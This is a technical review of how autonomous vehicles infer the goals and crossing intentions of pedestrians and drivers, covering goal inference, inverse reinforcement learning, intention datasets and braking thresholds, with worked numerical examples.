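Yin and colleagues use a table of such switching probabilities. *Online Intention Prediction via Control-Informed Learning* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead drops observations older than a set limit. A short limit lets the estimate adapt quickly but makes it sensitive to measurement noise, while a long one keeps evidence about goals the person has abandoned.

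The car has to do all this several times a second for everyone nearby. Finding the best path from each person's position to each goal takes most of the computation. If the map is fixed, a system can calculate the shortest distances once and look them up afterwards. Moving traffic complicates this, because the best path then depends on when the person takes it. Wu and colleagues reduce the computation by calculating route preferences from the street layout alone, then making movements into the path of an oncoming car less probable. Their program still needed about 150 milliseconds per goal region to predict ten time steps on a laptop processor. Processing twelve regions in sequence would take 1.8 seconds per pedestrian, which is far too slow without faster hardware or parallel processing. Yin and colleagues report about 547 updates a second for their simpler shortest-path model.

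### Reading drivers' manoeuvres

This method suits drivers better than pedestrians, because lanes and junctions limit where drivers can go. Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and the British company Five AI used these limits in an older system, IGP2, described in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2020). IGP2 assumes that each vehicle is heading for one of a limited set of goals, such as a junction exit or the visible end of a road. It also assumes that drivers build their routes from a few standard manoeuvres: following a lane, changing lane, turning, giving way and stopping.

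For each goal, IGP2 plans the best route from where it first observed the vehicle. It also plans a route that keeps the path the vehicle has driven so far and takes the best way to the goal from there. It scores both with a reward function that covers travel time, smoothness, the sharpness of bends and the distance to the vehicle in front. The likelihood is exp(β × (reward of the actual path and its continuation − reward of the best route)), which is the detour calculation with reward in place of metres. Albrecht and colleagues also set β to 1, but the two values aren't comparable, because one is per metre and the other per unit of reward.

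In one simulated scenario, the self-driving car is waiting to join a road while another car approaches the junction, slows and stops. A driver going straight on would have no reason to stop, so IGP2 infers that this one is waiting to turn across an oncoming vehicle. The self-driving car can pull out while the other driver waits. Across 100 variations of this scenario, IGP2 took 7.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 for a planner that assumed other cars would keep their speed and 12.9 for one that always waited for traffic with priority. In another scenario, where every method changed lane to avoid a slowing car, goal inference saved almost no time.

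Albrecht and colleagues also tested a version that planned for only the most probable goal and path of each vehicle. It was slightly faster in two of the four scenarios, but when they made a car slow down and then unexpectedly accelerate straight on, it had collisions in 2–3% of runs. The full system, which also planned for the less likely goals, had none. It is probably right, then, to plan for the whole distribution of goals. The driving times are weaker evidence, because the simulated drivers chose from the same manoeuvres that IGP2 assumes, and a simulated detector gave 90% probability to the correct manoeuvre.

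In *GRIT*, Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021) tested goal inference on recordings of real traffic at three German junctions and a roundabout. Their method keeps Bayes' rule but replaces the planning with decision trees, which are sequences of simple tests learned from recorded driving. A tree might test whether the vehicle is in the correct lane for a goal, then how it is angled. Each answer multiplies an initial likelihood of 0.5 by a weight, so an engineer can follow the calculation by hand. In one tree for going straight on, being in the correct lane multiplies the likelihood by 1.97, and pointing slightly left multiplies it by 0.30, giving about 0.29.

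A neural network had the highest accuracy overall. GRIT roughly matched it at two sites and was slightly less accurate at the other two. IGP2 was less accurate than both, partly because it gives a goal zero probability, however high its prior, if it can't find a plan to reach it. It found no plan to the driver's true goal in 1% to 10% of samples, depending on the site. IGP2 was also the only method too slow to run in real time.

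GRIT's simplicity also let Brewitt and colleagues use a logic solver to check its behaviour for every possible input, which road testing cannot do. At one junction, they tried to prove that GRIT always rates going straight on as the most probable goal for a vehicle in the straight-on lane. The solver found a counterexample in which the vehicle was in that lane but was slow, braking and angled left, and GRIT gave turning left a probability of 0.80. That prediction seems reasonable, and the rule they had tried to prove was too simple. They did prove that GRIT never gives going straight on a probability below 0.2 for a vehicle in that lane.

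The researchers also checked all 47 trees against a rule for a stopped vehicle with nothing stopped ahead of it. If the vehicle would have to cross a lane to reach a goal, an oncoming car in that lane should never make the goal less likely, and 44 trees passed. Such a proof establishes that the model follows the rule, but drivers may not behave as the rule assumes.

Later work built on this inspectability. *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (2022) uses IGP2 to explain a car's decisions in ordinary language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022) describes a related system, GOFI, which infers hidden objects as well as goals, so another driver's otherwise puzzling stop can be evidence of something the car cannot see.

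### Recent work on pedestrians

Pedestrians' past movement is a weaker guide to where they are going than a vehicle's, because they can turn within a step and don't have to follow lanes. Wu and colleagues tested their method on recordings of pedestrians. They drew 20 predictions of where a person would be five seconds later and measured how far the closest one was from the person's actual position. On recordings by the car-parts maker Bosch, the average error was 0.81 metres, compared with 1.00 for a filter that assumes the person keeps moving at their current velocity and about 0.9 for two neural networks. On a public German dataset with smoother position measurements, the networks did better than Wu and colleagues' method, with an error of 0.51 metres compared with 0.59.

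When Wu and colleagues added realistic noise to those positions, their method had a slightly smaller error, at 0.69 metres against 0.72 and 0.78. But the networks had trained on the clean positions, so retraining them with noise might have removed the difference. The measure also counts only the best of 20 guesses, a weakness it shares with the 20-path test of *LOKI*.

One of their examples shows how late the evidence of a pedestrian's intention can arrive. A pedestrian was walking towards the road as a car approached, and the model predicted that he would most likely stop. He crossed in front of the car, which had to brake. When it started one second later in the recording, the model gave crossing a higher probability, because he had come closer to the kerb without slowing down.

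Inverse optimal control is closely related to goal inference. It treats the observed path as the solution to an optimisation problem and infers the unknown parts of that problem, which can include the goal. The method by Zhou and colleagues allows the goal to be any position, so it doesn't need a list of candidate goals, which might omit the true one. It predicts a path from its current estimate of the goal, then corrects the estimate by comparing the prediction with the latest measured position. It also estimates how much weight each cost has in the optimisation problem, because the same path can fit different goals under different weights.

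Zhou and colleagues tested their method on a quadrotor drone, and Yin and colleagues tested theirs on drones and four-legged robots. These are useful tests of speed and of adapting to a new goal, but a robot programmed to reach a target fits the methods' assumptions much better than a pedestrian does. Wijayawardhana's (2025) master's thesis, *Real-time Intent Estimation using IOC for Motion Prediction of Pedestrians*, applies inverse optimal control to people on urban roads and reports high accuracy on synthetic and real pedestrian data, including when only part of the path is visible.

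### When the inference goes wrong

If the person's real goal is missing from the list, the probabilities still add up to one, so a goal that fits her path poorly can get a high probability. Suppose someone is walking to the driver's door of a parked car. Her path would be a 6-metre detour if she were continuing along the pavement and a 3-metre detour if she were crossing further along. With equal priors and β = 1 per metre, crossing gets a probability of 0.95 because continuing fits even worse. The system can check for this problem by looking at the likelihoods before normalising them. If even the best goal involves a long and growing detour, the list probably lacks the real one.

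A low β can also be a sign of a missing goal. In the maze experiment by Baker and colleagues, the model with one fixed goal matched viewers' judgments best at β = 0.5, while the models that allowed changes of goal or intermediate stops did so at 2.0 and 2.5. The fixed-goal model could explain a purposeful detour only as random movement. An engineer who finds pedestrians seem very erratic should therefore check the list of goals for missing ones before accepting the low β.

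Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this failure entirely. Brewitt and colleagues marked the possible goals at each site by hand and discarded any vehicle that reached none of them. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but the resulting accuracy figures exclude drivers whose goals were missing from the marked set.

Setting β too high causes overconfidence. At β = 3 per metre, a pedestrian's 2-metre swerve round a puddle raises the probability that she will cross from 0.1 to 0.98, which may only cause a needless stop. The opposite error is more dangerous, because two 2-metre steps along the pavement would reduce the same prior to less than one in a million, and she might still cross a moment later. The calculation also treats each step as independent evidence, though a single puddle may explain several of them. Typical signs of overconfidence are probabilities that jump between extremes,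 and goals rated 98% likely that people reach much less than 98% of the time. Yin and colleagues estimate β from the movement instead of fixing it in advance.

Some people near a road have no destination. A woman waiting for a friend might walk 2 metres one way and 2 metres back, twice. She ends where she began, so her detour is the full 8 metres for every possible goal. All the likelihoods fall equally and the probabilities return to their priors, as if the system had not observed her. Wu and colleagues' use of regions doesn't solve this, because they assume that her destination lies outside the circle around her.

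A "none of these" goal helps here. If it starts with a probability of 0.05 and counts every 2-metre step as a 1-metre detour, whatever the direction, its probability rises to 0.74 after her 8 metres of pacing. The car can't use this goal to predict where she will go next, so it has to allow for her walking in any direction, including into the road.

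## Learning what people value from recorded movement

Goal inference requires a penalty for every path a person might take. The pedestrian examples in the previous section assumed that the penalty grew with each extra metre at a rate of β = 1. That assumption can easily be wrong. Suppose a woman is heading for a shop 10 metres further along, on the far side of a road 7.5 metres wide. She can cross diagonally, walking 12.5 metres, all in the roadway, or she can walk 10 metres along the pavement and then cross at right angles, for a total of 17.5 metres. At 1.25 metres per second, she would spend 10 seconds in the roadway on the diagonal route and 6 seconds on the right-angle route.

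If the system scores routes by distance alone, the right-angle route is about 150 (e⁵) times less likely than the diagonal. The system would therefore treat her walk along the pavement as strong evidence that she isn't going to the shop, even though it is a sensible way to get there. A better score would include her time in the roadway, but then someone has to decide how many metres of extra walking should count the same as one second in the road.

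Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates what people value by searching for a reward function that would make their recorded behaviour likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward function and searching for behaviour that scores well.

### From recorded paths to weights

An engineer first chooses features, which are measurable properties of a path, and IRL then estimates a weight for each. Most of the pedestrian studies use a form that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed for drivers' routes. With the two features in the example, it is:

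P(path) = exp(w₁ × metres walked + w₂ × seconds in the roadway) / Z

*Z* is the sum of the exponential term over every path the person could take. The formula is the noisy-rational model again, with learned weights in place of a fixed cost per metre. The method gets its name because the formula gives the probability distribution with the highest entropy among all those that match the average distance and roadway time in the recordings. This means that it assumes as little as possible beyond those averages.

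Learning means finding the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The logarithm of a path's probability is its weighted features minus log *Z*. If w₁ rises slightly, the first term changes in proportion to the metres the person actually walked, and log *Z* changes in proportion to the average metres the model expects. The difference between the two gives the direction in which to move the weight:

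new weight = old weight + step size × (observed average − expected average)

Say that 8 of 10 recorded pedestrians crossed at right angles and 2 went diagonally. On average they walked 16.5 metres and spent 6.8 seconds in the roadway. Start with w₁ = −0.2 per metre and w₂ = −0.25 per second. Both routes then score −5, so the model gives each a probability of one half and expects averages of 15 metres and 8 seconds. With a step size of 0.1, one update gives:

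- w₁ = −0.2 + 0.1 × (16.5 − 15) = −0.05
- w₂ = −0.25 + 0.1 × (6.8 − 8) = −0.37

The recorded pedestrians walked further and spent less time in the road than the model predicted, so the update makes distance matter less and roadway time matter more. The right-angle route now has a probability of 0.77. Further updates raise it to 0.80, with weights of about −0.03 for distance and −0.38 for roadway time.

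A real street has far too many paths to list, so *Activity Forecasting* (Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues, 2012) divides the ground into cells and calculates the expected feature totals in two passes. The backward pass starts at the goal and scores every other cell for reaching it, which gives the probability of each next move. The forward pass starts where the person is, spreads the probability out according to those moves, and adds up the expected visits to each cell. Multiplying each cell's expected visits by its features and summing over all cells gives the expected totals. The program has to repeat both passes after every change to the weights, which makes training slow.

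Their update also differs slightly from the one above. It multiplies each weight by an exponential of the step size times the difference, so a weight can grow or shrink but never change sign.

### What the pedestrian studies found

*Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) applied the method to people walking near a robot, so that the robot could reach its goal quickly without getting in their way. It tied the learned preferences to features of the environment rather than to particular places, so that they would still apply if the surroundings changed or the robot moved somewhere new. Later pedestrian work has relied on the same argument.

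Kitani and colleagues tested the method on 92 surveillance videos from two scenes, in which people walked to a car, away from one, or straight through the scene. The model's 40 features came mostly from a program that labelled nine kinds of surface and object, such as pavement, grass, kerbs and cars. They trained the model on 80% of the data and measured how much probability it assigned to the moves people made in the remaining 20%.

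| Model | Average log-loss per step | Equivalent probability of the actual move |
|---|---|---|
| IRL | 1.594 | 20% |
| Looks at features one step ahead | 1.935 | 14% |
| Counts past moves at each location | 2.152 | 12% |
| Random walk | 2.197 | 11% |

The last column converts each loss *L* to exp(−*L*). The random walk gets 11% because there are nine possible moves. Counting past moves was hardly better, because few people had walked through any given spot. The IRL model could use what it had learned about pavements everywhere, and it predicted that people would stay on them even when cutting across the car park was shorter.

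This test favoured IRL, however, because Kitani and colleagues fixed each person's start and destination, and the one-step model could not use the destination. Part of the gap probably comes from knowing where someone is going. When the IRL model also had to infer the destination, its error for most activities approached its minimum after about 30% of the path. That may be soon enough in a car park, but someone who starts from a kerb is already in the traffic lane by then. The features also covered only the fixed surroundings, so the model could not learn how people respond to an approaching car.

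Destinations also mattered most in a later study, *Pedestrian Prediction by Planning using Deep Neural Networks*, by Rehder, Wirth and colleagues (2017). They used about 400 pedestrian tracks that they had labelled by hand in video from a car. One network predicted up to eight possible destinations from the pedestrian's image and positions. A second turned the destinations and a map of roads, pavements and obstacles into rewards, and a third used the rewards to plan paths. The system observed a pedestrian for three seconds, then predicted the next three.

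Rehder and colleagues compared their system with a filter that assumes people either stand still or keep their velocity. Their system's accuracy declined much more slowly over the three seconds, but its predictions were more spread out than the filter's in the first second, which is a drawback when a pedestrian is close to the car. Two quite different planning methods gave very similar results, and the researchers concluded that predicting the destination was the crucial part.

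Both studies assume that everyone has the same values. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2025) estimate separately how much weight each person gives to distance to the goal, distance from other people, and the effort of changing course. They update one person's weights at a time, then solve a game in which each person chooses a path in response to the others.

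They recorded people with a lidar at a busy intersection on a university campus. Their method had an average position error of 0.26 metres on this dataset, compared with 0.40 for IRL with shared weights and 0.29 for the best neural networks they tested. They claim in the abstract that the method improved on shared weights more than twofold on this dataset, but these figures show a 35% reduction in error. The claim does fit the average over all six datasets in the comparison, where the errors were 0.23 and 0.50 metres. Two of the networks did slightly better on that average, at 0.21 and 0.22.

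The campus result is also weaker evidence about crowds than it looks. After processing, Chandra and colleagues had 20 recorded walks, five in each direction, which they combined in threes to make 500 scenes. Most of the people in a combined scene were probably not there together, so they could not have reacted to one another. The same walk could also appear in both training and test scenes, unless the researchers split the walks between the two sets before combining them, which they do not report doing.

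Unlike these studies, *Modelling the Behaviour of Automated Vehicles when Interacting with Pedestrians in Jaywalking*, by Orfanou, Vlahogianni and Yannis, recorded people deciding whether to cross in front of an automated vehicle. It used a virtual-reality experiment in which participants stood at the kerb of a simulated street in Karlsruhe, away from any crossing, while a car approached, controlled by either a driver or an automated driving function.

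But Orfanou and colleagues estimated the car's reward, treating the pedestrian as an external object. They divided the car's situation into seven bands of time to collision, which is the time left before impact if neither party changes speed or direction. The estimated reward was higher when more time remained, as one would expect, but this gives no information about what the participants wanted. The researchers had not yet tested whether the reward could predict the car's behaviour.

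### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The weights in the worked example look like a discovery about pedestrians. Dividing one by the other suggests that people will walk about 13 metres to avoid one second in the roadway. But the recordings don't support that figure. All they establish is that the right-angle route is four times as likely as the diagonal, which requires

5 × w₁ − 4 × w₂ = log 4 ≈ 1.39

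This is one equation with two unknowns, and any pair of weights that satisfies it fits the recordings equally well. Which pair is learned depends on the starting weights. If both start at zero, the same rule ends at about +0.17 per metre and −0.14 per second. The positive weight on distance means that people in this model cross at right angles partly because they enjoy the longer walk.

Ng and Russell described the general problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They assumed that people act optimally. Under that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action is equally good. The maximum-entropy form rules out this answer, since a zero reward would make both routes equally likely and the recordings show a ratio of four to one. It also makes the probabilities unique but, as the example shows, not necessarily the weights. Chandra and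 colleagues' statement that maximum entropy makes the solution unique is therefore true of the probabilities but may not be true of the weights.

A common remedy is to prefer small weights. Here that gives a worse result, because the pair with the smallest sum of squares implies that people enjoy walking further. An engineer can rule out this pair by requiring both weights to be negative, but the engineer is then adding their own knowledge about pedestrians.

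In *Transferable Pedestrian Motion Prediction Models at Intersections*, Shen, Habibi and How (2018) explicitly built assumptions about what pedestrians value into their model. They fixed the reward for walking into an obstacle at −2.5 and required the weight for being on the road to be −0.5 or lower, in case the recordings varied too little to teach the model that people avoid the road. The learned weight was below −0.5 anyway, so that limit made no difference on their data. They also required that a spot on the road beside a crosswalk never score higher than the edge of the crosswalk.

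### Preference or mistake

More varied recordings can pin down the weights if the noisy-rational model is correct, but they cannot establish that it is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) separates a person's reward from their planner, which is how they turn what they want into actions, and shows that many combinations of the two produce identical behaviour. For example, someone who always picks the best action under one reward behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst action under its negative. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because the absurd combinations can be about as simple as the sensible ones.

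A pedestrian's recorded movement often has more than one plausible explanation. A man who steps out when a car is two seconds away may be in a hurry and willing to take the risk, or he may have misjudged the car's speed. The NTSB was similarly uncertain about why Elaine Herzberg kept walking in Tempe.

The noisy-rational model attributes all such errors to random variation, which is convenient but can distort the predictions. *LESS is More* (2020) points out that the model treats behaviour as a choice among the available alternatives, so a path's probability depends heavily on what those alternatives are. Suppose the program represents the diagonal route as two almost identical paths, half a metre apart. Each gets the same score as the original path, so the odds against a diagonal crossing fall from 4:1 to 4:2. Its probability rises from 20% to 33%, although neither the street nor the woman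 has changed. Weights learned on one grid of possible paths may therefore give different predictions on another.

Another option is to specify how people err before estimating or assuming what they want. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train a simulated pedestrian under explicit limits on perception, the interval between decisions and movement. The simulated pedestrian's behaviour was consistent with ten crossing phenomena that earlier studies documented in real people, including when they set off and how they adapt on the way across. It also had fewer collisions than the default pedestrian in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, but this result is less useful because real pedestrians sometimes walk into the path of a car. With this approach, researchers can check an assumption about, say, how well people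 judge speed in a separate experiment, which they can't do with a general term for random error.

### Does it matter for prediction?

If several rewards give the same probabilities, the car can use any of them on streets like those in the recordings, because it needs to know where the woman will go, not why. This answers much of the philosophical worry. But it may not hold in new places, and one of the main arguments for IRL is that its rewards carry over to them.

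On a second street, also 7.5 metres wide, the woman wants to reach a point directly opposite. She can walk straight across, which takes 6 seconds, or use a footbridge, which adds 40 metres but keeps her out of the roadway. The table applies three pairs of weights that all fit the first street.

| Weight per metre walked | Weight per second in the roadway | First street: crosses at right angles | Second street: walks into the road |
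|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | −0.38 | 80% | 25% |
| −0.20 | −0.60 | 80% | 99% |
| +0.17 | −0.14 | 80% | less than 0.1% |

These models make the same predictions for the first street, so recording more pedestrians there could not show which model is right. Recordings from the second street could, because one model predicts that almost everyone there will step into the road and another predicts that almost nobody will. If 25% of people on the second street walked into the road, that would give a second equation, and only the first pair would fit both equations.

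A model can also confuse a preference with a mistake and still predict well until the car does something new. Sounding the horn would probably stop a pedestrian who had misjudged the car's speed, but not one who was knowingly taking a risk. If no recorded driver sounded a horn, a model could attribute every such crossing to a taste for risk and predict the recordings well, yet fail to predict that a horn would stop the pedestrians who had misjudged the speed.

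The published tests of transfer are encouraging, but they are easier than the footbridge case. Kitani and colleagues trained their model on each of two scenes and tested it on both. On scene A, using weights from scene B raised the average error from 9.9 to 10.4 pixels. On scene B, weights from scene A gave a lower error than scene B's own weights, 7.5 pixels compared with 9.0, perhaps because scene A had more videos. Both scenes involved the same three activities, and the error measure did not penalize differences in timing of up to 15 steps.

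Shen and colleagues used three intersections in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 100 to 186 training paths from each. Their features include the surfaces 1 and 3 metres away as well as the one underfoot, because people often walked on the road close to a pavement or crosswalk but never far out in the road. The recordings don't include the pedestrians' goals, so the program alternates between estimating the goals and adjusting the weights. It also scales down the evidence from long paths, which reduces the overconfidence that comes from treating every step as independent. It predicted the next 5 seconds of movement from 2.5 seconds of observation. The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and actual paths. The comparison method learned typical patterns of movement at each intersection, without a map or a list of goals.

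| Tested at | Trained at A | Trained at B | Trained at C | Comparison method, trained where tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.44 | 1.36 | 1.67 | 2.44 |
| B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| C | 1.70 | 1.67 | 2.03 | 3.60 |

The weights from intersection B gave the best predictions everywhere, even at A and C, which had weights of their own. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because pedestrians at B kept more strictly to pavements and crosswalks, which made their preferences easier to learn. They also write that the model trained at C outperformed the comparison method, but its error at B was slightly higher, 1.07 metres against 1.03.

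The weights transferred between three intersections in one city, but these results do not show that they would still work where a barrier, a faster road or a footbridge changed people's choices. The researchers also placed the possible goals at each intersection by hand, which gave the model some of the most useful information about the new place. A fairer comparison would have given the other method the same goals and map.

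### When IRL is worth using

The case for using IRL instead of a network that predicts paths directly is strongest when there are few recordings. With a hundred or so paths, it makes sense to estimate a handful of weights and let a planner derive the predicted paths from them, as Shen and colleagues did. Most of the model's knowledge then comes from its features, so a missing feature can lead to wrong predictions. If delivery vans often block a pavement and the model has no feature for vans, it may learn that people dislike the pavement, then predict that they will avoid pavements on streets where no vans park.

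IRL is also a reasonable choice for places where nobody has recorded pedestrians yet, but only if the training streets offered similar trade-offs. An engineer can check this without much extra work by training the model several times from different starting weights and comparing the predictions for the new street. If they differ as much as the footbridge predictions do, the recordings don't determine which prediction is right, and the system shouldn't report a confident probability based on any one model. Agreement is less conclusive, because all the models share the same features and the same assumption about how people err.

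The third reason is that engineers can inspect the model. A weight for each second in the roadway is easier to check than the millions of parameters in a network, and a positive weight on distance is an obvious sign that something is wrong. Rehder and colleagues used a network to calculate the rewards, which made their model harder to inspect. An engineer can display their reward map but can't read from it how much a second in the road lowers the reward. Even simple weights only explain how the model made its prediction, and the pedestrian may have had different reasons for moving that way.

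IRL can also be slow to make predictions. Shen and colleagues' predictions took between 0.35 and 0.61 seconds of processor time, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 seconds for the alternative method they tested. A car at 25 mph travels between 4 and 7 metres in the time the IRL predictions took.

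## Judging whether a pedestrian wants to cross

Goal inference and IRL both need movement, so the car can learn little from them about the woman at the kerb until she takes a step. A human driver would instead look at whether she is facing the road or a shop window, whether she has turned her head towards the traffic, how close she is to the edge, and whether there is a crosswalk or a bus stop beside her. Crossing-intention models learn from video to use these cues.

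A typical model takes in about half a second of video. Its inputs are usually the detector's box around the pedestrian, the image inside the box, the wider scene and the car's own speed. Some models add an estimate of body pose. The output is either the probability that the pedestrian wants to cross or the probability that she will cross. Research papers often use "intention" for both, although they are different.

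### Wanting to cross and crossing

In *PIE*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) introduced a dataset of driving video from Toronto that separates intending to cross from actually crossing. According to the project's web page, *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset*, 519 of its 1,842 pedestrians intended to cross and did, 894 intended to but did not, and 429 did not intend to. A car that correctly identified every pedestrian's intention and braked for all who intended to cross would have braked for 1,413 people, of whom only 37% crossed.

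Some of the 894 pedestrians may have crossed behind the car or further along. *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (2024) explains that the crossing label covers only crossings in front of the recording car. The intention label applies to anyone who wants to cross the street at all. Estimating whether someone wants to cross is still useful, because a person waiting for a gap may step out as soon as the car slows.

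### Labels made by onlookers

None of the intention labels comes from the pedestrians themselves. For PIE, people watched short clips that ended before showing whether the pedestrian crossed, and judged whether the pedestrian wanted to. The researchers averaged the answers, so a label of 0.5 may mean that every viewer was unsure, or that half were certain the pedestrian wanted to cross and half were certain of the opposite. *Diving Deeper* treats these labels as estimates of intention rather than ground truth.

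*PSI* (2021) used 74 annotators, with between 9 and 24 watching each video. The annotators judged frame by frame whether the pedestrian intended to cross in front of the car, and explained each change of mind in writing. Their responses show how a judgement develops, which a single label per clip can't do, but they are still only the annotators' judgements of what the pedestrian intended.

JAAD is an older dataset of 346 clips from North America and Europe. According to *Diving Deeper*, its crossing labels record only whether the person crossed in front of the car, though some papers describe them as intention labels. *PCICF* (2025) similarly relabelled PIE using where each pedestrian started and finished. Those labels are more objective, but they can't distinguish a person who gave up waiting from one who never wanted to cross. *Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* (2024)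 instead added reasons to PIE's labels, such as waiting for a safe gap or working at the roadside.

A model's accuracy on intention labels therefore measures how often it agrees with onlookers. If the onlookers misread someone, a model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. Accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. Rasouli and colleagues report that the first PIE intention model, in 2019, was 79% accurate. But 77% of PIE's pedestrians were labeled as intending to cross, so answering "yes" every time would do almost as well if the test set had the same mix.

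### What the 2026 models achieve

The four studies below used recorded video, simulation or virtual reality, and none tested its model on a car in traffic.

Wu, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *ESIA*, predict for everyone in view together. They give each possible answer a cost, called energy, and choose the combination of answers with the lowest total. For one person, the cost depends on two estimates, one from her own appearance and position and one from the surroundings. In an example from PIE, these gave crossing probabilities of 0.36 and 0.22. With the paper's weights for that dataset:

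- crossing costs 2.5 × (−log 0.36) + 1.2 × (−log 0.22) + 0.3 ≈ 4.7
- not crossing costs 2.5 × (−log 0.64) + 1.2 × (−log 0.78) ≈ 1.4

The extra 0.3 is a penalty for contradicting the estimate from the surroundings. The model also adds penalties for pairs of people when several are close together, based on whether it predicts the pair will act alike. When a group sets off, this can raise the estimate for someone half hidden among them.

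ESIA uses about half a second of observation to predict crossing over the next one to two seconds. The last column below is calculated from the other three, which together determine roughly what share of each test set crossed.

| Test set | Accuracy | Crossers it caught | Crossing predictions that were right | Accuracy of one answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 92% | 88% | 86% | about 70% ("not crossing") |
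| JAAD, mostly people crossing or about to | 73% | 87% | 73% | about 60% ("crossing") |
| JAAD, everyone visible | 88% | 85% | 62% | about 82% ("not crossing") |

The full JAAD set adds 2,100 people who are away from the road and not crossing, according to *TrajFusionNet* (2025). Including them raises ESIA's accuracy by 15 points, although more of its crossing predictions are wrong. ESIA's PIE scores also show that it predicts whether pedestrians cross rather than whether they want to. The scores imply that about 30% of cases were crossings, close to the 28% of PIE pedestrians who crossed and far from the 77% who seemed to want to.

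An earlier model, PedCMT, was 93% accurate on PIE using only the pedestrian's bounding box and the car's speed, so it is unclear how much posture and scenery add on that dataset. The human driver in the recordings may also have slowed because the pedestrian was obviously about to cross, so the speed may already reflect a person's judgment. In a driverless car, the speed would partly reflect the system's own earlier prediction.

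*Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses cues such as gaze, hesitation, distance from the kerb and nearby traffic. It was 88% accurate on the first release of the PSI dataset, where the best earlier models reached 83%, and 73% accurate on the larger second release. These tests used recorded data and probably overstate how well the model would work on the road, because the gaze and hesitation cues come from written descriptions, apparently by the same annotators who judged the intentions. A note that a woman is hesitating already contains much of the answer, and a car would have no annotator to write one. Removing the gaze and hesitation cues reduced accuracy only to 86%, but removing the information about the situation, which includes an encoding of the written descriptions,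 reduced it to 73%.

The model also measures how unusual each case is compared with its training data. Leaving out the most unusual 20% raised accuracy from 88.8% to 93.5% on the first release and from 70.8% to 75.2% on the second. The abstract gives the gain as at most 0.4 points, which looks like a mistake. A car on the road can't leave out unusual cases, so it would have to treat these pedestrians as people who might cross. The measure also doesn't catch every doubtful case. When parked cars hid one pedestrian's lower body, the model gave a crossing probability of 0.23 with low uncertainty.

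*VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses two general-purpose AI models. When the car is at a junction and within 15 metres of a pedestrian, the first model generates a written description of one camera image. The second takes that description, a log of positions and speeds, and six worked examples from the PIE dataset. It predicts whether the pedestrian will yield and classifies them as a child, an adult or a senior.

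The system was 92.3% accurate in 112 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, compared with 88.4% without the six examples and 78.4% for a rule based on distance and speed. Three classifiers trained on simulated data were between 73.5% and 82.4% accurate, but they were tested on only 34 scenarios, so that comparison is rough. The system's accuracy was 71.4% in the 14 most ambiguous scenarios, and it was right on 21 of 24 recorded clips from the PIE dataset.

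In a separate set of 200 simulated encounters, near misses fell from 124 with the distance rule to 33. Part of that gain comes from better braking, because the rule used a cruder brake controller. With the same controller but no worked examples, there were 57 near misses. The car also braked needlessly for only 3 of the 108 pedestrians who yielded, down from 8. There is still serious doubt about whether the software is fast enough for real traffic. A car at 30 km/h covers 15 metres in 1.8 seconds, but CARLA ran in a mode in which the simulated world waits for the software.

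The fourth study, *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (Li, Feng and Krueger, 2026), predicted pedestrians' paths rather than their intentions. It used 537 usable trials in which 51 people in virtual-reality headsets walked across the path of automated shuttles. From two seconds of movement, the basic model predicted where a person would be two seconds later with an average error of 23.9 cm. Head direction reduced this to 23.2 cm and eye direction to 23.0 cm. Eye direction combined with facts about the situation, such as whether the shuttle was yielding, reduced it to 21.9 cm. These gains are small, and a car's cameras 30 metres away could hardly measure eye direction as well as a headset does.

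### How far ahead to predict

The distance a car needs to stop under hard braking is what it would travel at its initial speed in 0.8 seconds at 25 mph, or 1.4 seconds at 45 mph. Under gentle braking at 3 m/s², these times rise to 1.9 and 3.4 seconds. A prediction one to two seconds ahead can therefore allow a comfortable stop at 25 mph, but at best a hard stop at 45 mph. The car may have another second or so while the pedestrian walks from the kerb into its path.

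Predicting further ahead gives the car more time to respond but relies on weaker evidence. In the study by Li and colleagues, the basic model's error was under a centimetre when predicting half a second ahead and 24 cm at two seconds. Adding facts about the situation made predictions slightly worse up to one second ahead and better from 1.5 seconds on. A system that looks three seconds ahead will probably have to rely more on crosswalks, signals and traffic than on posture.

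*Inferring Pedestrian Motions at Urban Crosswalks* presents an older method that first classifies whether each pedestrian intends to cross and then, for those predicted to cross, estimates how soon they will.

### Where to set the braking threshold

If a car fails to predict that a pedestrian will cross, it can usually still avoid a collision by braking hard when the person steps out. The penalties are the same as before, 1 for a needless stop and 10,000 for hitting a pedestrian. If 1 missed crossing in 200 ends in a collision, the average penalty for a missed crossing is 50. The car should then brake when the probability of crossing is above 1 / (1 + 50), or about 2%.

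The table applies this to the earlier invented example of 1,000 people at kerbs, 20 of whom step out. The model's probabilities are roughly correct in each range.

| Brake when the probability is at least | Missed crossings | Needless stops | Total cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 6 | 406 | 98.6% |
| 10% | 3 | 26 | 176 | 97.1% |
| 2% | 1 | 74 | 124 | 92.5% |
| 0% (always brake) | 0 | 980 | 980 | 2.0% |

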